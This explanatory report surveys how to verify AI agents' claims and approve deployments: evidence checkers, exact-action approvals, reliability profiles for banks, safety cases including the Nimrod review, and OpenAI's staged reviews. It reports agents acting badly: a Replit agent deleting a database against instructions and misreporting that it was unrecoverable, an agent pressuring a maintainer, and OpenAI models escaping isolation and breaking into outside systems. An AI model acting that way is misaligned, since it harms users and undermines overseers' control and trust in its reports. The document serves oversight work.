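Software can also use fixed rules to check some claims in the agent's final message, for example by comparing "tests pass" with the recorded test runs and "focused fix" with the list of changed files. It would need a small language model to pick out claims in looser wording, which could introduce errors. It would also have to remove passwords and internal addresses before posting a summary, because logs can contain both.

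Nobody has yet tested whether these summaries help reviewers. Estes and colleagues plan to compare people who see only the code changes, people who see the raw log, and people who see the extracted evidence. They will mainly measure how often each group approves incorrect changes.

### Systems that check claims or rerun work

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that automates more of the checking. It judges whether an agent met a list of requirements. One model searches the log and the final state of the files and data, then proposes findings and cites where each one came from. A separate checker fetches the cited content. It compares exact values mechanically and sends anything that needs interpretation to a model that sees only the finding and the cited passage. Each verdict comes with a receipt that lists the evidence.

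In one example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report, and the agent replies only that it has done so. The saved report gives Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data the agent retrieved adds up to $1,832.48. Sauron marks as unmet the requirement that the two match.

The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, tested Sauron on 100 simulated personal-assistant tasks with 2,586 requirements that people had already judged. It disagreed with the people on 65 of them (2.5%), at a cost of about $3 per task. They also planted faults in other tasks and compared each faulty version with a clean one:

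| Checker | Faulty versions flagged | Clean versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, reading only the agent's response | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric, with the full log as well | 84% | 13% |

Autorubric, an existing tool that uses a language model to grade work against a list of criteria, gave misleading results when it had only the agent's response. Adding the log helped a great deal, except when an action had silently failed to change any data. In those cases, Autorubric flagged clean versions more often than faulty ones, while Sauron made no mistakes because it also checked the data. All the tasks came from one agent in one simulated setting, so the 97% figure may not hold elsewhere.

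In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied whether organizing the evidence is enough without checking it. They had six language models review code changes written by GPT-5.4, many of which left out required behavior. The models first received organized notes on the changes, the requirements and possible gaps. With these notes, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the defective changes in the main test set, but also 62% of the acceptable ones. Given the results of the project's official tests instead, it judged 122 changes without a mistake.

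The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the same official tests determined which changes counted as defective, so GPT-4.1 mainly had to read a result correctly. The smallest model sometimes reported that tests had failed when they had passed. When a check gives a clear answer, it is safer for software to apply it directly. The result for the unchecked notes is more useful to a company choosing a review tool. A tidy list of possible problems made the models reject more changes, whether sound or defective. It could affect people in the same way, although the study didn't test people.

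A company reviewing new work doesn't have official tests for it. Guo and colleagues therefore had a model write a test for each change and kept only tests that failed on the old code, since a test that already passes can't show that the change fixed anything. A small model judged the cases that these tests and other automatic checks couldn't decide. The whole system caught 76% of the defective changes but rejected 66% of the acceptable ones, so it isn't ready for use. The small model made most of the wrong rejections.

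Other systems leave the verdict to a person and make the evidence easier to reach. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns a recorded session into a diagram in which a reviewer can start at a claim and follow links to the files, commands and tests behind it. In one session, an agent added a function to a Python library and mentioned one passing test run in its final status. The diagram showed that an early run had tested the function's main behavior and a later test covered an error check the agent had added after that run.

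In LEDGER, software copies the underlying records, but a language model decides which records support each claim. Kim and colleagues warn that these links can be wrong. They present two case studies and don't measure whether reviewers catch more errors with it. *TRACER* (2026) trains the agent to attach the supporting tool result to each sentence as it writes, so no one has to reconstruct the link later. But the agent is choosing its own evidence, so a separate check still has to confirm that the result supports the sentence.

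### Approving one exact action

Checks on a finished report come too late to stop a wrong payment. Before an action, the equivalent safeguard is to have the person approve a fixed description of it and to have software refuse anything else. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, sets out a design that would work as follows for the £120 refund:

1. The agent prepares the request without carrying it out. The request gives the target (the card used for this order), the amount (£120) and the expected effect (total refunds on the order rise from £0 to £120).
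2. The software computes a hash of the request, and the manager approves that exact version. The approval carries the manager's name, works once and expires after 15 minutes.
3. Just before paying, the software computes the hash again and checks that the order still has no refunds.
4. The software makes the payment and stores a receipt with the approval, the provider's payment number and the observed effect.

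If the agent changes the amount to £130, the hash no longer matches. If a colleague refunds £50 by phone while the request is waiting, the hash still matches, but the check on earlier refunds fails. In both cases the software stops and prepares a new request. It also stops if the manager is away, because the refund needs explicit permission.

The record of the approval also needs to come from outside the agent. In Zhao's example of the firm whose agent emails attachments, a person has to approve each email through a separate server, which records the recipient and the file's hash. The agent emails a document to a press address after a user confirms in the agent's own chat window. The server has no approval for that recipient and file, so if its records are complete, the email broke the policy. The chat confirmation shows only that someone using that account clicked a button. A single approval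 can cover a list of documents for one recipient, so approvals can be exact without a prompt for every email.

Exact approval ensures that the software does what the person approved, but not that the person understood it. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command with its text in front of them. Similarly, in the earlier case of the auditor who was supposed to receive only totals, a hash would confirm that the agent sent the approved file, but not show that the file contained raw invoice rows. The description has to state the effect in terms the reviewer can judge, such as "sends 412 individual invoices to an outside address".

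### Why the agent's own evidence is not enough

An agent that has misunderstood something will usually repeat the misunderstanding in any evidence it writes, so a check mark based on the agent's account can give false confidence. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that had to make Django, a framework for building websites, reject any value other than true or false in one kind of search. The agent added a check that looked right and wrote its own test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to "true", so the new code still accepted 1. The official test, written by other people, exposed the fault.

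The UT Austin slides describe a more serious case from July 2025, in which an agent on the software platform Replit deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The agent admitted the deletion but said that nobody could restore the data. A restore worked, but someone who relied on the agent's account might never have tried to recover the data.

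Agents can also pressure the people who check their work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that an agent in one of its tests had tried to persuade the human maintainer of a software project to approve its code, and that the maintainer refused.

Outside records can contain mistakes too, but a payment provider's mistakes are unlikely to match the agent's. The provider's record is not independent, however, if the agent can edit it or if it only copies what the agent sent. The retailer therefore has to check who can write to each record as well as where it is stored.

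### Where claim-by-claim checking fails

The checker may apply the wrong requirement. Sanayei and colleagues examined 65 cases in which Sauron's verdict differed from people's, and found that 62 came from different interpretations of the requirement, not of the evidence. In 48 of them, Sauron applied the requirement more strictly than people did. The same could happen with the refund policy if "within 30 days" meant 30 days from the order in the old version and from delivery in the new one. Software using the old version would return a confident verdict backed by genuine records. As with the formal rules that people misread, accurate checking doesn't correct a wrong rule. Showing the policy's wording and version next to each verdict at least gives the manager a chance to notice the mistake.

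The check may also be irrelevant to the claim. In Guo and colleagues' study, when a generated test failed on the new code, the change was defective 82% of the time. When a test passed, the change was acceptable only 30% of the time. That was about the same as the rate for all changes in the test set that altered any code, so a pass gave almost no information about whether a change was acceptable. A single fault is enough to make a test fail, but a test can pass without ever exercising the missing behavior. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a passed check would have failed if the claim had been false.

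Missing records cause a different problem, because a reviewer may mistake their absence for evidence. Sauron can mark a requirement only as met or unmet, and it chooses unmet if it runs out of time before finding the evidence. This is a cautious rule for grading agents, but reporting a policy violation because the retailer had lost a log would be unfair. In another of Zhao's cases, the approval server's log for one hour is missing. Zhao marks the email from that hour as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping fault.

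Software can detect a missing record only if it knows which records to expect. In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) committed to a list of 30 experiments before running them, and each experiment produced a signed receipt. When they withheld a single receipt, their checker returned "inconclusive" on whether the records covered every experiment. The retailer's ticketing system could provide such a list because it stores each request before the agent starts work.

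If the retailer approves cases with claims marked "without a record", teams also have an incentive to keep fewer records, because a missing record can't contradict a claim. To discourage this, the retailer could decide in advance that, for example, an unsettled claim blocks any refund above £500. Zhao has not tested this way of checking claims, but suggests testing it by planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often checkers reach the right verdict, including "undecidable".

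Finally, there may be too many verdicts to read. At 800 requests a day and seven claims each, the retailer would produce 5,600 verdicts a day. The software could show the manager only the cases where it finds a problem. Suppose that 2% of the refunds are wrong, and that the software flags 97% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones, as Sauron did with planted faults. It would flag about 31 cases a day, half of them false alarms. At two minutes each, the manager could review them in about an hour, though refunds that depend on a photograph would take longer.

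A shorter list also makes the reviewer depend on whatever selected the items. *HANSEL*, a system that reopens the web pages an agent relied on, reduced the average number of pages to inspect from 5.2 to 2.4, but missed about 14% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant. It also sometimes presented the model's own reasoning as text from a page. Participants rated their confidence at 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 with the ordinary display, but they were not significantly more accurate with HANSEL. Some checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps. The manager should therefore also open a random sample of the refunds that the software did not flag and compare them directly with the payment, mail and account records.

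## Approving a deployment within stated limits

Claim-by-claim checks suit work an agent has finished, but a committee that permits a deployment is approving work the agent hasn't done yet. The statement "this agent is reliable" is too vague to test. Someone first has to turn it into a bounded claim, which specifies the conditions and period in which the agent is supposed to be reliable, so that a test could show it to be false.

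Hsu and colleagues propose a standard form, the Agent Reliability Profile, for such claims in banking and finance. Their September 2026 paper is a working draft circulated for comment.

### What a profile contains

A profile starts with the scope of the claim:

$$S(D) = (T, O, A^+, A^-, C)$$

D is the deployment, and the five items in brackets are the limits within which the bank claims that it is reliable. The draft mentions a loan agent that fetches credit records, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses before each change to the bank's systems. With invented details, its scope might be:

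| Symbol | Meaning | Loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| T | Autonomy tier: how much the agent does alone, and who takes over if it can't continue | T2: it works through many steps, but a loan officer approves every change and sees which record it affects |
| O | Operational design domain: where and for whom the agent works | Personal loans of up to £15,000 for individual UK applicants |
| A⁺ | Permitted kinds of action | Read credit records, calculate affordability, fill in the application |
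| A⁻ | Prohibited kinds of action | Approve or refuse a loan, contact the applicant, pay out money, change access rights |
| C | Control envelope: the safeguards around the agent | Approval before each change, read-only access to credit records, a log of every tool call |

The tiers run from T0, where the agent only reads or suggests, to T4, where it acts without approval inside limits that software enforces. The draft sorts actions into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo.

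Every entry can turn out to be false. The claim about actions is false if the agent's credentials would let it pay out a loan, even if it has never tried. The claim about its domain is false if a small business applies and the agent continues instead of stopping. The claim about controls is false if a safeguard appears in the bank's policy but isn't switched on.

The full profile adds four things to the scope:

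$$P(D) = \{S(D), E, F, V, I\}$$

**E** is the evidence, with a label showing where each entry came from. The bank may have measured it, compared it with the live settings, taken it from a signed document or relied on a named owner's word. The label can also show that there is no evidence.

**F** is the set of floors, which are minimum conditions that good results elsewhere can't offset. The loan agent's floors might be that it never tries to approve a loan and never invents an income figure. If it processes 299 of 300 test applications perfectly but tries to approve the other one, the bank can't issue the profile, even if software blocked the attempt. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because an agent that tries to approve about 1% of applications could still pass all 300 tests.

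**V** sets how long the claim is valid and which events end its validity early. **I** identifies the issuer, the deployment, the method and the signatures, so a committee knows who vouches for the claim and which agent it covers.

### When approvals are too quick to count

The loan agent belongs in T2 only if the loan officers really review its changes. Suppose its first month's log contains 6,000 approvals, with a median time of two seconds, and no edits or refusals. Under the draft, an autonomy claim fails if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". So the bank would have to classify the agent as T3, the tier for agents that handle a whole task and ask for help when they are uncertain, even though its software still requires approval for every change.

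Under the new label, T3, the bank must now test whether the agent asks for help at the right moments, how quickly a person takes over, and whether that person receives enough information to do so competently.

The draft doesn't set a number of seconds or a refusal rate that distinguishes actual review from automatic approval, and Hsu and colleagues say that any threshold needs field testing. Few edits and refusals could also mean that the agent is very accurate. The draft lists seeded errors as possible evidence, but leaves open whether such tests predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real work. Hsu and colleagues also want protections that keep employers from using the results to punish staff.

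A new deployment has no approval log, so a committee can't confirm the T2 claim before launch. It could approve a short trial on a few hundred applications and check the log before allowing more.

### How an approval expires

In both of the draft's worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts alerts about financial crime, the profile lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. Changes that would ordinarily void a profile include:

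- a new kind of work or a more consequential kind of action
- the removal of a critical safeguard
- a new accountable owner
- new ways for agents to delegate work to each other
- a change to the model or the surrounding software that could alter tested behavior

If the loan agent's vendor released a new model on the twelfth day, the bank would suspend the profile and test the agent again. Some smaller changes need only a partial retest, but the draft doesn't specify which ones.

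Frequent expiry keeps the evidence current but creates more approvals. A bank with 125 agents on monthly profiles would have 1,500 renewals a year, or about six every working day. A committee that received them all would probably start approving them by reflex too, so it would need to delegate the routine ones and focus on the agents whose scope or results had changed.

Hsu and colleagues offer a partial remedy for banks whose employees build many agents on one internal platform. The platform gets its own profile, which sets an upper limit on what any agent built there can do, and each agent's profile refers to it. This avoids repeated testing of the same safeguards, but a single breach of the limit voids the profile of every agent on the platform.

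### Who has tested the claim

The form of a profile stays the same at three levels of assurance, but the evidence gets stronger:

| Level | How the bank gets it | What a risk committee could check | What it would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | Software compiles the bank's documents and settings, and a named owner signs | Whether any entries lack evidence, and whether documents and settings conflict | That the agent behaves as described |
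| 2, validated | The bank tests the agent in its own environment | Which tests ran, which floors the agent passed and what the tests left out; it could also order a rerun | That the bank's own staff chose hard enough tests |
| 3, verified | A qualified outside assessor runs the tests | The assessor's signed report, qualifications and conflicts of interest | The assessor's judgment, and that the tests resemble real work |

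Level 1 can be useful even though nobody runs the agent. If a policy limits the loan agent to read-only access to credit records but its credentials also allow changes, the profile must show the conflict. At Level 2, the bank tests what the credentials permit.

Parts of the claim can have different levels, and the headline level is the lowest of them. If the bank pays an assessor to verify the permitted actions (Level 3), tests the domain and safeguards itself (Level 2), and only asserts the autonomy tier (Level 1), the headline is Level 1. This stops a bank from advertising the level of its best-tested part as if it applied to the whole agent. It also draws attention to the autonomy claim, which even an outside assessor can't verify without the bank's approval logs.

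None of the three levels lets a committee compare its agent's results with another bank's, because each bank tests in its own environment. The draft therefore proposes a separate benchmark in which an independent assessor runs agents through the same hidden scenarios. The results would be comparable, but the scenarios would be less like the agent's real work, so the benchmark doesn't raise the assurance level.

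Nobody yet knows whether profiles improve decisions. The draft reports no trials with real committees, and its plan starts with the more basic question of whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words. The plan allows for stopping if Level 1 profiles cost too much or don't help anyone decide. Hsu and colleagues expect profiles to speed up the acceptance of agents. Faster approval could just mean less scrutiny, so a trial should measure whether committees with profiles refuse more unsuitable deployments.

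The form is also limited to recording which safeguards a bank has chosen and whether they work. The bank and its regulators decide whether those safeguards are enough.

### Safety cases and missing links

A safety case is a structured argument that the risks of using a system in a particular way are acceptable. It consists of a claim, the argument for it and the evidence supporting that argument. Aviation, nuclear power and railways have used safety cases for years.

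Suppose the bank claims that the loan agent can't send applicants' data to anyone who shouldn't have it. The bank argues that the agent has three possible ways to send data outside the bank, and that each one is blocked.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What a reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't send email | A list of its live credentials | The evidence supports the step |
| It can't reach the open internet | A test in which every connection failed | The test used last year's network settings |
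| It can't save files to folders that outsiders can open | The bank's policy on shared folders | The policy shows the rule, not the actual settings |

The reviewer can find the weakly supported steps in the second and third rows by asking whether each piece of evidence would look different if the step were false. The policy on shared folders, for example, would read the same even if someone had set up a folder wrongly.

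But checking every row can't reveal a missing one. To find one, the reviewer has to assume that all three steps are true and imagine how data could still get out. For example, the agent sends queries to a credit agency, and if the query form has a free-text box, the agent could put another applicant's details there. A person who works with the form every day is more likely to think of this than a committee member who has seen only the argument.

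### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British military surveillance plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel most probably escaped during mid-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The plane's makers and owners had finished its safety case the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

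The executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures at all three organizations involved:

| Organization | Role | What the Review found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Manufacturer, responsible for the first two phases of the safety case | Left 40% of hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately didn't disclose the scale of this to its customer |
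| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team | Customer, responsible for the third phase | Didn't read BAE's reports carefully, but signed off the work |
| QinetiQ | Independent adviser | Signed off the work without reading any of the reports |

The hot pipe was hazard H73, one of those that BAE had left open and unclassified. The safety case's claim was that the aircraft was safe, and its argument was that engineers had dealt with the hazards, but the evidence was missing for a large share of them. Signatories could probably have discovered this by opening the reports and counting. Instead, the handover and sign-off took place at a PowerPoint session, according to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

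After the sign-off, the ministry's team went through the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable", which the Review calls plainly wrong. A reviewer who then counted the open hazards would have missed H73. To catch the error, the reviewer would have had to ask what new evidence justified the rating.

The Review attributes much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base were the most likely to know better, but they had little chance to object because they had no part in writing the safety case and few knew it existed.

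Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the Nimrod crash. BAE responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Some doubt about the physical cause is reasonable because most of the wreckage disappeared, but it doesn't excuse signing reports without reading them.

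The Review didn't recommend abolishing safety cases. It recommended that the ministry:

- write them in-house instead of paying industry to do it
- give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role
- keep one concise case for each type of aircraft throughout its life, with a single register of risks
- call them "Risk Cases", so that authors would look for risks instead of assuming safety

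In a December 2009 statement titled *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including those for a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority.

In his 2017 speech, he also shares a list of traps from the safety researcher Tim Kelly. One is a diagram containing the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, with a reference to a hazard log where the situation turns out to be less straightforward. Another is a team that can build a safety case but has nobody with the skill to challenge it.

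### OpenAI's staged reviews

AI developers have started to borrow the method. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new abilities can emerge in unexpected ways.

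OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes how the company handles a model during research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI can halt training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

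| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments, with no internet access during training | Isolation and monitoring | OpenAI's strongest models try to break out |
| Internal deployment | In employees' real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | The model's own behavior, automated filters and monitoring | Tests of its behavior, including replays of past coding work, and of how easily people can monitor it |
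| External deployment | Among the public | The model's own behavior, filters and later investigations | More safety tests, alerts from internal use and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders |

The stages matter because evidence for approving one doesn't justify approving the next. Proof that an isolated model can't reach the internet no longer applies once employees give it internet access, so the next review has to rely on evidence about how the model behaves.

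An incident on September 20 shows that one step in such an argument can be sound while the next is weak. An agent in training found a flaw in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That doesn't include the time people take to decide to give the order, which may have been most of the delay in September.

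It's harder to tell how independent these reviews are. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was replacing that version, but the November document keeps the advisory group and the board committee.

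There is some evidence that the committee does more than sign off. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had formally requested delays to models twice and had asked for more data many other times. Still, OpenAI produces most of the evidence and makes the final decision. The committee's review also covers a model in general. If a bank gives the model credentials and customer data, it creates a new deployment. Hsu and colleagues would treat the developer's tests as useful evidence about that deployment, but not as a substitute for the bank's own tests.

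### Profiles and safety cases compared

| | Agent Reliability Profile | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Level 1 should be cheap because software compiles most of it; outside verification costs more, and the draft gives no prices | Often high, because people write each argument for one system; Nimrod's cost several hundred thousand pounds |
| Independence | Visible in the level, though nobody has yet settled who qualifies as an assessor | Depends on who reviews it; Nimrod's independent adviser didn't read the reports |
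| Comparability | Standard terms make descriptions comparable, but results only through the shared benchmark | Low, because each argument has its own structure |
| Danger of empty paperwork | Owners fill in every field without asking whether the safeguards are enough | Authors write a long argument for a conclusion they already hold |

A profile would have exposed some of Nimrod's problems, since a field marked "absent" is harder to overlook than a gap in a long report. It would have helped less with H73 once the ministry's team had rated it "Tolerable", because the field would then have contained an answer signed by its owner, and someone would still have had to question that answer.

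A bank can also follow both approaches by having the staff who work with the agent write down its risks and paying an outsider to test their answers. Profiles reach the highest level only through an outside assessor. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases written in-house because he objected to consultants who wrote about aircraft they barely knew, but he also recommended independence as one of four principles for military aviation.

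A short profile is probably enough for most agents that only read and draft. An agent that can pay out money or change access rights justifies a safety case too, because the committee needs a reason to believe that the safeguards are sufficient as well as switched on. In either case, the committee could assign one member to argue for refusal and give them time to examine the underlying records before the meeting. This would supply the skill that Kelly found missing and take perhaps a day's work for each major approval.
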